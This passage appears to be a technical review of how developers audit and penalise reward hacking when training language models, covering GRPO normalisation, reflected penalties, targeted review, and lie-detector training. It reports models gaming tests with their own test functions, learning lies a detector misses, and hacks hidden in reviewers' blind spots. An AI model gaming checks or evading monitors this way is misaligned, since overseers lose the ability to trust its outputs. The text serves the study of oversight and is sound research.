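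Another safeguard comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that GRPO builds on. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) describes how PPO treats positive and negative advantages. When an advantage is negative, PPO stops pushing down the probability of a token (a word fragment in the output) once it has fallen by a set proportion, typically 20%. Penalties of 5 and 50 both stop having any effect at that point. The rule matters only if the developer makes several updates from the same batch, because the probabilities haven't changed before the first update.

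This safeguard works in only one direction, so nothing limits the size of a penalised token's contribution if other updates have made that token more probable. In tests without a KL penalty, *CPGD* (2025) found that training with the ordinary rule collapsed. An extra cap for negative advantages kept training stable, but it sometimes removed the correction altogether. *BAPO* (2025) warns that updates may explode in size when improbable tokens with negative advantages accumulate. Neither paper studied audits, but a rare, heavy penalty creates the kind of large negative advantage that these safeguards handle badly.

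### The limit on a penalty under GRPO

Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which prevents an advantage of −28.7 in a small group but also limits the effect of a large penalty. Li and colleagues prove that in a group of *K* outputs, no advantage can fall below −(*K* − 1)/√*K*, however large the penalty.

The reason is that a very low reward also increases the standard deviation. Suppose one output's reward is *d* below the group average. The other outputs must then be above the average by a total of *d*. The standard deviation is smallest when they share this equally, and even then it is *d*√*K*/(*K* − 1). Dividing −*d* by this gives the limit, and *d* cancels out. For eight outputs the limit is −2.47. (Li and colleagues use the version of the standard deviation that divides by *K* − 1. Dividing by *K* instead gives a limit of −2.65.)

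In an example group, the coding model produces four hacks, which pass the tests and earn 1, and four failures, which earn 0. An audit then catches one hack.

| Reward for the caught hack | Its advantage | Advantage of each uncaught hack | Advantage of each failure | Total for the four hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hack caught | none | +0.94 | −0.94 | +3.74 |
| 0 | −0.72 | +1.21 | −0.72 | +2.90 |
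| −1 | −1.77 | +1.06 | −0.35 | +1.41 |
| −49 | −2.47 | +0.39 | +0.33 | −1.32 |
| −999 | −2.47 | +0.36 | +0.35 | −1.41 |

A reward of −49 has a larger effect than a reward of −1, partly because it shrinks the advantages of uncaught hacks. But those advantages stay positive, and lowering the reward from −49 to −999 changes almost nothing. Failures also get a positive advantage, nearly as large as that of uncaught hacks, so the update hardly distinguishes between the two.

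At an audit rate of 2%, about 92% of groups with four hacks contain no audited hack, and these groups reinforce their hacks in full. If each audited hack gets a reward of −49, the four hacks' total advantage averages +3.35 across all such groups, compared with +3.74 without audits. An infinite penalty would lower the average only to +3.34. If the algorithm didn't divide by the standard deviation, a reward of −49 would bring the average to zero, as full review would.

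In this group, even an unlimited penalty doesn't discourage hacks on average until the audit rate reaches about 25%. Li and colleagues work through a similar case at 28%, using the inverse-propensity correction. Audits remove almost all of the reinforcement for hacks but don't reverse it, whereas full review with the same target reward would reverse it.

Their training runs in Countdown-Code agree with this calculation. With the inverse-propensity correction and a 28% audit rate, hacks made up 19.06% of outputs in the last ten steps when the algorithm divided by the standard deviation, and 0.82% when it didn't. Each figure comes from one run.

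### Other cases where the size of a reward is lost

Research on other problems has found the same effect. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that when a group has two outputs, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. A penalty of 1,000 then has the same effect as one just large enough to put the caught hack's reward below the other output's.

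*Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates* (Gupta, 2026) analyses a choice between a safe action that always pays 0.9 and a gamble that pays 1 80% of the time and nothing otherwise. The safe action pays more on average. But if all the gambles in a group get the same result, the average group-normalized update favours the gamble because it wins more often than it loses. Subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation correctly favours the safe action.

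Auditing whole groups makes hacking the same kind of gamble. If the developer audits every output in 2% of groups and none in the rest, hacks score higher than failures in 98% of the groups containing only these two kinds of output. On average, training in these groups reinforces hacks 96% as strongly as it would without audits, whatever the size of the penalty. It discourages hacking on average only if the developer audits more than half of the groups.

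The size of a penalty for wrong answers can also stop affecting what a policy learns. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) studies a simple simulated policy that can answer a question or abstain. The penalty for a wrong answer was about 4.5 times the reward for a right one, so answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was at least 81.8%. Under GRPO, the policy learned to answer whenever that chance was above 50%.

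Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify a reward that the developer meant to be small. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, gave language-model agents in a simulated household a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed at the task, differences in the bonus could dominate the advantages. The largest advantages were about the same size across a tenfold range of bonus sizes, and the agents always ended up completing 1% of tasks or fewer. Removing only the division restored their performance to the level without a bonus.

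### The reflected penalty

If standard GRPO limits the effect of a large penalty, the developer needs to know how large a penalty is useful. Li and colleagues propose a moderate one, which they call the reflected penalty. If a passing output earns *a* and an ordinary failure earns *b*, a caught hack gets 2*b* − *a*, which is as far below the failure reward as the pass reward is above it. For the coding model, this reward is −1.

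Suppose the developer audits all four hacks in the earlier group. If each hack gets a reward of −1, its advantage changes from +0.94 to −0.94, so training discourages hacks as strongly as it would have encouraged them. If each gets 0, all eight outputs have the same reward and the group has no effect on training. A reward of −49 would give the same advantage as a reward of −1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference.

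Li and colleagues tested this in a programming environment based on LeetCode coding problems. A model with 4 billion parameters could pass each problem by solving it or by supplying its own test function. A passing program earned a reward of 3.5 and an ordinary failure earned 0.5, so the reflected penalty set a caught hack's reward to −2.5. Training lasted 40 steps and started from a model that hacked in about a quarter of its outputs.

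In one comparison, the researchers audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step. Hacks made up 46.37% of outputs in the last ten steps when caught hacks received the same reward as ordinary failures, and 0.04% with the reflected penalty. In another run with a somewhat different audit rule, a penalty that put caught hacks only a quarter as far below failures also suppressed hacking.

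Some penalty was useful even when the researchers reviewed every passing output. In three runs where caught hacks earned the failure reward, hacks still made up 21.09%, 1.37% and 8.36% of outputs at the end. With the reflected penalty, no hacks remained in any of the three runs. Correct programs that also supplied their own tests kept the full reward, which helped sustain the habit of supplying tests. Giving hacks the failure reward did not counter this in groups where every passing output was a hack.

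Rare random audits aren't enough when the penalty is moderate. In the coding example, lowering a hack's reward from 1 to −1 is a penalty of 2, so by Becker's formula the audit probability must be at least 50%. Li and colleagues made the reflected penalty work with far fewer reviews by targeting certain groups. When they audited a random 33% of passing outputs in the LeetCode environment, the same penalty failed.

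### A 10% audit budget

Targeting reviews at passing outputs didn't prevent hacking when the review budget was lower. With 10% of passing outputs reviewed and the reflected penalty, hacks made up 40.2% and 45.0% of outputs at the end of two runs. Li and colleagues then lowered the reward for a caught hack to −11.5, four times as far below the failure reward as before.

The heavier penalty reduced hacking only temporarily. Hacks fell to 2.0% of outputs around steps 16 to 20 but rose to 10.2% in the last five steps. When the researchers reset the optimizer's record of earlier updates and continued training, hacks reached 44.9% within ten steps. Li and colleagues had predicted that hacking would stay below 10% in the continuation, so their analysis does not explain the relapse.

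They also tried correcting the advantages after dividing by the standard deviation. For each audited group, the program calculates the advantages once with the original test scores and once with the audited rewards, then multiplies the difference by a chosen factor. If the factor is one divided by the audit probability, the average advantage equals the one full review would produce.

In the group of four hacks and four failures, each hack has an advantage of 0.94 before any audit. Auditing all the hacks and giving each a reward of −1 lowers that advantage by 1.87. If the group has a 10% chance of being audited, the program multiplies this change by ten, so each hack in an audited group gets an advantage of 0.94 − 18.7, or about −17.8. No reward could produce such an advantage in a group of eight under standard GRPO. The hacks' average advantage across audited and unaudited groups is −0.94.

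Both versions that Li and colleagues tried succeeded at the 10% budget. In one run, they kept the targeted audits and multiplied the change by 3.1, and hacks made up 0.04% of outputs in the last ten steps. In the other, they audited groups with equal probability and divided the change by that probability, and hacks made up 0.82%. These runs used 456 and 540 reviews, while a run with the uncorrected reflected penalty used 801 and failed. It used more reviews because its budget was the same share of passing outputs, and continued hacking kept the number of passing outputs high.

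These results suggest that the main obstacle is how the penalty enters the update, rather than low audit rates. The evidence is limited because each successful method had only one run at this budget, and the heavier penalty also looked successful halfway through its run.

Keeping the correction out of the reward can also fail. Moya and colleagues' audit correction changes the parameter update directly, and Li and colleagues adapted it for Countdown-Code. The original version had broken the model within one training step. With the adapted version and an audit rate of 28%, hacks rose to 64.80% of outputs, or to 15.20% when the part that protects the growth of the pass rate was removed. The tests still rewarded every hack in full, so the correction had to outweigh that reward at each step.

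### What noisy corrections cost in accuracy

A correction that enters the update properly can still be too noisy. In Countdown-Code, the inverse-propensity correction and the whole-group correction both reduced hacking to about 2% or less, but their randomness lowered accuracy compared with targeted audits.

Unfinished answers explain only part of this loss. With the inverse-propensity correction, between 3.3% and 13.9% of answers reached the length limit, compared with 0.2% to 1.6% under targeted audits. Li and colleagues let the model continue these answers to twice the limit, but only 9 of 1,779 were correct. Among finished answers, models trained with the correction were still 4.5 to 5.9 points less accurate.

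Li and colleagues could not identify which part of the randomness causes the harm. In one run with the correction applied to whole groups, they made audits more likely in groups with fewer passes, which recovered 6.8 points. When they use targeted audits with the reflected penalty, they accept some bias in the average update to reduce noise.

The noise would be worse at the 2% rate in the coding example, because a correction applied after the division would multiply the change by 50. A hack in an audited group would then get an advantage of about −93. Li and colleagues did not test audit rates below 10%.

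### Compared with limited liability

The limit on advantages resembles limited liability, because both set a minimum audit rate that no penalty can lower. A contractor with little to lose will cheat if audits are too rare, however large the stated fine. In the group of four hacks and four failures, an uncaught hack gains 0.94 and a caught one loses at most 2.47. The formula for honest reporting, *V*/(*V* + *L*), then gives a minimum audit rate of 0.94/(0.94 + 2.47), or about 28%. The true minimum is slightly lower, about 25%, because catching one hack also reduces the advantages of the others.

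The model's limit comes from the developer's choice of algorithm, whereas the contractor's comes from wealth and the law. Larger groups raise the model's limit slowly. The lowest possible advantage is −3.75 with 16 outputs and about −7.9 with 64, and reaching −49 would take a group of about 2,400. The limit also depends on how the software forms groups. In Wang's experiments, the software pooled every step of every attempt at a task, so a group could have up to 200 members and the limit was about −14.

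The developer can also remove the limit by not dividing by the standard deviation. In Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues found that doing so with targeted audits raised the share of correct outputs late in training by 4.45 to 11.05 points across three runs. The models also wrote 18% to 30% more text. But without the division, large penalties enter the update at full size, which brings back the noise seen at the 2% audit rate in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*.

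A fine also affects only the contractor who pays it, whereas a penalty in training changes the advantage of every output in the group. When one hack in the example gets a reward of −49, the advantage of each failure rises from −0.94 to +0.33. Training then increases the probability of code that doesn't work, only because an expert happened to review a hack in the same group.

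## Choosing which outputs to review

A developer who can afford to review 200 outputs from a batch of 10,000 can draw them at random or pick the ones that look most suspicious. Random review has a fixed cost, gives unbiased estimates and leaves the model no rule to learn about which outputs get reviewed. Targeted review finds more hacks for the same money, but the developer learns nothing about the outputs that aren't picked.

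Suppose the developer has a suspicion score, such as another model's guess that the code special-cases the tests. The score flags 1,000 outputs, including 400 of the batch's 500 hacks. The other 9,000 outputs contain the remaining 100. The developer can divide its reviews between the two classes and choose outputs at random within each.

| Reviews of flagged outputs | Reviews of other outputs | Hacks caught, on average | Standard error of the estimated number of hacks |
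|---|---|---|---|
| about 20 (purely random) | about 180 | 10 | 153 |
| 70 | 130 | 29 | 100 |
| 150 | 50 | 61 | 138 |
| 200 | 0 | 80 | no valid estimate |

To estimate the total number of hacks, the developer counts each caught hack once for every output it represents. In the second row, a flagged hack counts about 14 times and any other hack about 69 times. With this split, the developer catches three times as many hacks as with random review and estimates their number more precisely. Random review uses nine tenths of its reviews on outputs that are nearly all sound and covers only 20 of the doubtful ones.

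The inverse-propensity correction works the same way in training. The developer divides each correction by that output's audit probability, so a caught hack receives about −13 if it was flagged and −68 if it wasn't. The average reward is still the same as under full review, and audits add half as much total variance to the rewards as they do under random review. The third split lowers this variance by only about a fifth, because an unflagged hack receives −179 on the rare occasions when a reviewer catches it. The developer has to know the probabilities to make these corrections, so it should set them before drawing the sample and record them.

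The policy in the last row loses the guarantee because it never reviews the other 9,000 outputs. The review results would look the same whether those outputs contained no hacks or thousands. The developer can't divide by an audit probability of zero, and a larger penalty doesn't help because the expected penalty is still zero. (Townsend's verification region also leaves some reports unchecked, but those reports require the highest payment, so nobody gains by making one falsely.) The 100 unflagged hacks keep their full reward. They may become rarer if they resemble the flagged ones, but training may also shift towards whatever kind of hack the score misses.

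### Audit scoring in insurance

Insurers choose claims to investigate by counting red flags, such as falsified documents, pressure for a quick settlement or a policy bought shortly before the loss. Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009), in *Optimal Auditing with Scoring*, added this practice to the theory of costly verification. In their model, the insurer ranks each combination of flags by how much more common it is among fraudulent claims than among honest ones. The insurer's costs are lowest when it investigates every claim ranked above a cutoff and none below it.

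Under a fixed rule for choosing which claims to audit, being audited is still a matter of chance for claimants in the model, because they can't control which flags their claims raise. A fixed rule is therefore consistent with the case for random audits.

The researchers calibrated the model with car insurance data from a large European company. About 8% of claims were fraudulent, the average claim cost €1,284 and an investigation cost €280. With thirteen flags, the best cutoff sends 9.23% of claims to investigators, including 67% of the fraudulent ones and 4% of the honest ones. Investigators find fraud in 57.8% of those claims, compared with 8% if claims were chosen at random. A random investigation would recover about €103 on average, much less than it costs. The researchers estimate that the scoring rule would save 41% of what the company lost to fraud, before counting any deterrence.

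An investigation pays for itself only if the chance of fraud is above 280/1,284, or about 22%. Dionne and colleagues show that the insurer may do better with a lower cutoff, because the extra investigations deter other people from filing false claims. The insurer must again commit to carrying out these investigations. If investigators earned the same bonus for every fraud they caught, they would neglect the types of customer among whom fraud is harder to find, so the bonus should be larger for those types.

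Fraudsters may learn to suppress some flags. If a flag appears on 40% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones, it remains informative until seven in eight fraudsters can suppress it, when it becomes equally common on both. Training can have the same effect on a coding model, even if the model has no information about the flags, because hacks that raise no flag are still rewarded and become more common.

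A suspicion score also misses the kinds of fraud that the people who chose its training data overlooked. Most of the fraudulent files in the study came from claims that staff had already found suspicious. In a random sample of 1,000 files from claims the insurer believed to be clean, 55 contained some indication of fraud. A company that investigated only suspicious claims wouldn't have opened those files.

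### Reviewing groups with few passing outputs

In each batch, Li and colleagues sorted the groups by how many outputs passed the cheap check. They then reviewed every passing output in each group, starting with the group that had the fewest passes, until the budget ran out. They did not use a suspicion score to choose outputs.

The reason is how GRPO computes advantages. Suppose all the passing outputs in a group of eight are hacks. A single hack gets an advantage of +2.47, four hacks get +0.94 each, and seven get +0.35 each. The reflected penalty reverses these advantages when a reviewer checks the whole group, so one review of a lone hack changes the update seven times as much as one review in a group with seven hacks. Li and colleagues prove that their order removes the most reinforcement from hacks for a given number of reviews, among rules that review whole groups, use only pass counts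 and apply a fixed penalty. The proof assumes that a review is worth no more in a group with more passes, which could fail if hacks were concentrated in groups where nearly everything passes.

The researchers tested the rule in the LeetCode environment with a budget of one third of passing outputs and three training runs per method. With the rule, hacks almost disappeared within about ten steps in every run. When they reviewed whole groups in random order with the same penalty, hacks made up 36% to 52% of outputs in the last ten steps, compared with 53% without audits. Reviewing single outputs at random did no better, at 46% to 56%. On new problems, models trained with random group order hacked in at least about half of their responses, compared with 0.3% or less for models trained with the rule.

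The targeted rule also used about half as many reviews, an average of 1,353 per run against 2,575. At $10 per review, that is about $13,500 per run instead of $25,800. The saving came largely from the rule's success, because the review budget was a share of passing outputs and fewer outputs passed.

Better detection explains only part of the difference in hacking. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of the targeted reviews found a hack, compared with 44% to 46% of the reviews in random order. The targeted reviews also found the hacks that training was reinforcing most.

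When caught hacks received only the failure reward, reviewing the groups with the fewest passes first did no better than choosing them at random, which left hacks at 42% of outputs in a single run. That rule rarely reaches groups where at least 12 of 16 outputs passed, and the share of hacks in those groups rose from about half to over 80%.

A better selection rule could reduce the number of reviews further. In Countdown-Code, a rule that chose which groups to review using the true verdicts matched the pass-count rule's results with 648 reviews instead of 1,403. No developer could use this rule, because reviews are how developers learn the verdicts, but it suggests how many reviews a very good suspicion score might save.

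The version of the whole-group correction that recovered most of the accuracy lost to noise used unequal probabilities of this kind, with a minimum of 10%. With this version, hacks fell to 0.27% of outputs. But the researchers chose the probabilities using expert verdicts on 5,250 other passing outputs, more than three times the 1,498 reviews in the training run. A developer paying $10 per review would need a cheaper way to set them.

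The best order also depends on the purpose of the reviews. Li and colleagues cite Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, who prioritized groups with more passes because this made their estimates of the training signal that full review would give more precise.

### A threshold that training can exploit

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* tested a different kind of targeting. The researchers scored outputs with both the reward model used in training and a second reward model built on another family of language models. They audited an output whenever the first score exceeded the second by more than a fixed threshold, set so that the rule would select 5% of the starting model's outputs. The penalty was 20, the same as in the random audits at a 5% rate.

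AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's in 73.1% of comparisons, the best result for any policy short of full review. This was about two points higher than with random audits at 5%, and the 95% interval for the difference was −1.0 to 5.3 points. However, the expert score ended no higher than it did without audits, so it gives little support to the judges' preference.

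The targeted rule also became more expensive during training because the two reward models disagreed more often as the model changed. The rule audited 8.2% of outputs over the run instead of 5%, which at $10 per review would have cost about $252,000 instead of $154,000. It raised the judges' preference by 0.26 percentage points per 1,000 audits, nearly the same as the 0.28 for random audits, and *Rent-Seeking Language Models* concludes that the two methods are equally efficient.

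That comparison is somewhat unfair to the targeted rule, because later audits add less than earlier ones. Random audits at 20% used 2.4 times as many reviews as the targeted rule and reached 71.4%. Interpolating between the random-audit results at 5% and 20% suggests that random audits at 8.2%, the targeted rule's rate, would have reached about 71%. The targeted rule may have been two points better for the same number of reviews, but with three runs per policy the difference could be chance.

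A model can learn during training to keep its outputs' disagreement scores just below a fixed threshold. If it does, the scores should bunch there, as firms' declared profits do around tax thresholds. To test for this, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of scores on either side of a narrow window below the threshold, then compared the number of outputs the curve predicted in the window with the actual number.

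They found 3.7% more outputs than the curve predicted, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 7.5%. The same calculation gave 0.1% for a run with random audits, where the threshold had no effect on rewards. The difference was 3.6 percentage points, with an interval from −0.2 to 7.6, so the evidence for bunching is weak. Any avoidance was also small, since the share of outputs above the threshold rose during training.

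### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Targeting made the difference between success and failure in one experiment and little difference in the other, but the experimental conditions were very different.

| | Li and colleagues, LeetCode | *Rent-Seeking Language Models* |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for a review | Few outputs in the group passed | Two reward models disagreed by more than a threshold |
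| Share reviewed | A third of passing outputs | 8.2% of all outputs |
| Penalty under random review | The same at any audit rate | Larger when audits are rarer |
| Fault | One way of tampering with the tests | Many habits that the reward model overrates |
| Prevalence at the start | 24% of outputs were hacks | A tenth of outputs exceeded the tolerance |

The penalty probably explains most of the disagreement. The reflected penalty needs an audit probability of at least 50% under random review, but the LeetCode budget covered only a third of passing outputs. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, the penalty rose as audits became rarer, so the expected penalty stayed the same.

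Another experiment by Li and colleagues supports this explanation. They applied the whole-group correction to randomly selected LeetCode groups, with the same budget of one third. Hacks fell below 2% of outputs in two of three runs and to 3.44% in the third. Random selection could therefore control hacking once the correction made up for the missing reviews.

The type of fault matters too. In LeetCode, the model hacked by supplying its own test function, so penalising this in some groups made it rarer in the others. The chat model didn't rely on a single trick, so penalising one overrated answer teaches the model less about the next. Without audits, formatting accounted for about 35% of the score gain that the expert score didn't match, and longer answers for about 22%, with some overlap. Chat scores are also continuous, so groups can't be sorted by how many outputs pass.

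When hacking is already widespread, random reviews find plenty of it, and targeting can't raise the detection rate by much. A good score can help more when hacks are rare. In the coding example, 40% of flagged outputs are hacks, compared with 5% of the whole batch. But when hacks are rare, low pass counts may mostly flag hard problems that the model solved honestly once or twice. Li and colleagues started all their runs after hacking had spread, so they didn't test whether the rule could prevent it.

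In both experiments, targeted review did at least as well as random review on the main measure when the stated penalty was the same and large enough to matter. As training progressed, the number of reviews fell under the pass-count rule and rose under the threshold rule, so targeting doesn't inherently require more reviews over time. A developer can prevent an increase by ranking the outputs in each batch and reviewing a fixed number from the top.

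### Sending items to human or AI raters

Researchers have also used a small evaluator's uncertainty to decide when to use a larger, better one. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a small reward model to compare two answers and to estimate how far each pair lay from its training examples. They sent pairs above a distance threshold to a much larger reasoning model. The method ignores uncertainty caused by two answers being about equally good, because a stronger judge can't resolve it.

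On RM-Bench, a set of comparisons designed to mislead reward models with superficial style, the reward model alone was right 68.0% of the time and the larger judge 88.1%. Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to the judge raised accuracy to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for the same number of random pairs. The benefit in training was smaller. With about 18% of pairs sent to the judge, the trained model's score on a benchmark of difficult requests rose from 28.1% to 29.8% when the pairs were chosen by uncertainty and to 28.5% when they were chosen at random. Xu and colleagues didn't scale up the judge's verdicts to make up for the pairs it never saw, which puts random selection at a disadvantage, as in LeetCode.

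Selecting outputs by uncertainty misses mistakes that the evaluator makes with confidence. On the safety questions of another benchmark, Xu and colleagues sent 42.5% of pairs to the judge and got 90.0% accuracy when they chose the pairs by uncertainty and 91.6% when they chose at random. That gap is small and could be noise, but reward hacks are a more serious case because the evaluator accepts them.

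Comparing two evaluators helps only if they miss different errors. Neither reward model in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* gave noticeably lower scores to answers that repeated a user's mistaken suggestion, although the expert score for those answers was 0.4 to 1.4 standard deviations lower. There is no particular reason to expect an audit rule based on disagreement between these two models to select such answers.

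The same condition applies when the expensive rater is a person. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied fact-checking of AI outputs by people and AI raters. Combining their ratings according to the AI rater's confidence gave better results than relying on either alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) attributes such gains to humans and AI making different errors, and to having some way to exploit those differences.

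Suppose an AI rater is confident about 80% of items and is right on 95% of those, but on only 60% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is then 88%. If human reviewers are right on 85% of both kinds of items, sending them the uncertain 20% raises accuracy to 93%. If they are also right on only 60% of the uncertain items, the developer pays for human review and accuracy stays at 88%.

The calculation also requires the AI rater's confidence to track its accuracy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a cheap judge should ask for guidance when it needs it, which requires well-calibrated uncertainty, and notes that language models report their uncertainty unreliably. One alternative is to select cases where several models disagree. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) used this method to choose the cases on which experts would help revise the written instructions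 for AI annotators. A few hours of expert work produced better instructions than months of earlier expert annotation and revision. Experts can have more effect this way because improved instructions affect every later label.

Selective checking can also help a coding agent that is already trained. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) used a small model to score each action the agent proposed, and generated alternatives only when the score was low. This happened at 3.4% of steps and raised the share of software tasks solved from 75.5% to 77.2%, at 9% extra cost. In a preliminary study, checks at regular intervals helped less than checks concentrated near the end of a task. They didn't train the agent against these scores, so it couldn't learn from them what gets past a check.

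When the scores do feed into training, the developer should also have people review a random sample of the items that the AI rater scored with high confidence. If the rater's accuracy on these items is 95%, a hundred reviews would estimate it with a standard error of about two percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a fall to 85%. Without these reviews, the developer has no independent check on four fifths of its labels.

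## Audits that err or can be recognised

People who review a random sample of an AI rater's confident verdicts will find its mistakes only if they notice the faults it missed. Let *q* be the detection rate, the chance that a review of a hack exposes it. The expected penalty for a hack is then *pqF*. An agent can avoid that penalty by not hacking, but it can also reduce it by switching to hacks with a lower *q* and still keep the gain from hacking.

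Training can produce the same switch even if the model doesn't plan it, because hacks that reviewers miss are still rewarded. Suppose a hack gains 1 and the penalty is 50.

| Kind of hack | Detection rate | Average reward with 2% audited | With 20% audited | With everything audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 90% | 0.1 | −8 | −44 |
| Subtle | 10% | 0.9 | 0 | −4 |
| In the experts' blind spot | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

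More reviews or a larger penalty can compensate for a low detection rate, but not for a rate of zero. They can even increase the harm from hacks that experts never notice, because on tasks where honest attempts fail, those become the only hacks that raise the model's expected reward.

The audit results would look like success. Suppose a batch of 10,000 outputs contains 450 obvious hacks and 50 in the blind spot. Reviewing every output, for $100,000, would expose about 405 hacks. If training then removed the obvious hacks while blind-spot hacks spread to 500 outputs, the same review would find nothing, although the true hack rate would still be 5%.

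Ten independent reviews of an output would expose a subtle hack 65% of the time and cost $100, but reviewers who share a blind spot would all miss the hacks in it. Missed hacks also make clean reviews weaker evidence. If reviewers notice only one hack in ten, 300 clean reviews rule out hack rates above about 10%, instead of 1%. A developer can estimate the detection rate *q* by planting known hacks among the reviewed outputs, but only for the kinds of hack it knows how to plant.

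The problem may grow as models improve. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people who hand more of their work to an AI system lose the first-hand knowledge they need to catch its errors. It cites a benchmark of doctoral-level science questions on which experts with PhDs score about 65% and the leading model of 2026 scores about 94%. The benchmark tests answering questions, though, and checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, a programmer can test a fix on new inputs even if they couldn't have written it.

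### Informed oversight

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a general version of this difficulty, called the informed oversight problem. *Informed oversight*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, presents it as a game in which an overseer chooses the reward for each of an agent's outputs. The overseer wants the agent to do its best by the overseer's standards. This can fail even when the overseer is more capable than the agent, because the agent may have produced the output using information the overseer doesn't have.

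In one example, the agent solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and submits only part of its answer. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but will probably reach a different solution, so it can't tell whether the submitted part belongs to a correct one. In another, the overseer wants pictures without hidden messages but can't detect such messages. It has to score all the pictures alike, so the reward gives the agent no reason to leave messages out.

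A comment on the entry points out that the Sudoku problem is easier to fix. The overseer can reward the agent for showing the rest of its solution, which proves that the submitted part is good. A short proof could show that a picture has a hidden message, but not that it has none. Code review involves both problems. A model can show that its fix works on a particular input, but it can't easily show that the code has no fault on any other input.

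The entry also considers letting the overseer see the agent's thoughts, which would provide the missing information only if the overseer understood how the agent thinks.

In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposed solving the problem with rare detection and large penalties. The overseer needs a method that has any chance above zero of detecting each forbidden action. The overseer then sets the penalty in inverse proportion to that chance. Saunders took the principle from Jeremy Bentham, who stated it in 1789, long before Becker.

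Saunders's main example is an agent that must write an original essay using a library too large for the overseer to search. Suppose the library has 10,000 books and the overseer compares each essay with 20 chosen at random. The overseer has a 0.2% chance of catching an essay copied from one book, so the penalty for being caught must be 500 to cancel a gain of 1 from copying.

The scheme works less well when the agent isn't sure what is forbidden. An essay on Shakespeare might accidentally resemble 50 books, which would give it about a 10% chance of being penalised and an average loss of 48. An essay on an obscure blog post that resembled one book would lose only 1 on average. Saunders warns that the agent would avoid Shakespeare even if that essay were more valuable. It would also favour actions that would be hard to detect if they turned out to be forbidden.

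Setting each penalty according to the probability of detection in that case would remove this distortion. The expected penalty for a violation would then be the same whether it was easy or hard to detect. Saunders considers knowing these probabilities exactly unrealistic, but notes that a safe underestimate would still deter known violations. But in a blind spot the only safe underestimate is zero, so no finite penalty is large enough.

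Bergemann and colleagues show that a principal who oversees two agents with unknown biases can get close to the best possible outcome by making each agent's reward depend on what the other does. Their result requires the biases to vary in only a few ways, which the principal must know in advance, so it doesn't help with a fault that nobody has thought to look for.

### Training with a lie detector

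Experiments with lie detectors show how a model's behaviour can depend on the detection rate. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built about 65,000 examples in which an assistant has information it might have reason to hide. Each example has a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicts the information. They used 5% of the examples to train a detector, a simple statistical classifier that estimates from a language model's internal activity whether an answer is a lie.

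They then simulated a cheap labeller who prefers lies and an expensive one who prefers the truth. The expensive labeller reviewed every answer that the detector flagged. A truthful answer was worth 1, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2. With these values, the simulated labellers preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time, and usually preferred the truth to a detected lie.

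The researchers used these preferences to train an 8-billion-parameter model in two ways. In one, they trained a reward model on the preferences, then used GRPO to train the language model on the reward model's scores. In the other, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the existing pairs of answers without generating new ones.

If the detector catches a share *q* of lies, lying earns 2(1 − *q*) − *q* = 2 − 3*q* on average. Telling the truth earns 1, so honesty should earn more whenever *q* is above one third. But models trained with GRPO lied in most of their answers until the detection rate reached about 70%.

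| Training method | Detection rate on the original lies | Lies in the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The simple calculation fails because *q* changed during training. The detector caught 57% of the lies in the original examples but missed nearly all the lies that the trained model wrote. An undetected lie received twice the reward of a truthful answer, and GRPO let the model try several answers to each question and reinforced those that scored well. Models trained with DPO could not try out answers in this way. They lied somewhat more as the detection rate fell, but in fewer than a quarter of answers at realistic rates.

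A higher detection rate also left fewer undetected lies for the reward model to learn from. At a 57% detection rate, about 25,000 of the 58,500 pairs used for preference training would contain an undetected lie, compared with about 2,900 at 95%. With so few examples, the reward model had trouble learning to tell undetected lies from detected ones. When the researchers gave a reward model the true reward for each answer, it learned the difference better, and the detector had to be more accurate before training produced honest models.

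This makes the results hard to extend to stronger models. Larger reward models may need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses, but the detector became slightly more accurate as the language model grew from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

The KL penalty also affected how often the model lied. With a detection rate of about 70%, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while a strong one brought lying close to zero. The model started out mostly honest, so the penalty helped keep it that way. At a detection rate of about 90%, the strength of the penalty made much less difference. Developers who have dropped the KL penalty would need to rely more on the detector.

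Cundy and Gleave also compared the detector with random checks. Suppose 10% of 120,000 answers are lies, and a detector trained on 300 of them catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers. Finding the training examples and reviewing the flagged answers would take 18,000 expert reviews. By their formula, lying would then earn −0.4 on average. The same number of random reviews would catch only 15% of lies, and lying would earn 1.55. Random reviews would need to cover a third of all answers, or 40,000, for honesty to earn at least as much as lying. The detector therefore saves more than half of the reviews, but the saving disappears if training pushes its detection rate below one third, whereas the model can't lower its chance of being picked at random.

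The detector was still somewhat useful after training had pushed the model's lies below the detection threshold. Many of those lies scored much higher than truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping another monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the first.

### False alarms in training

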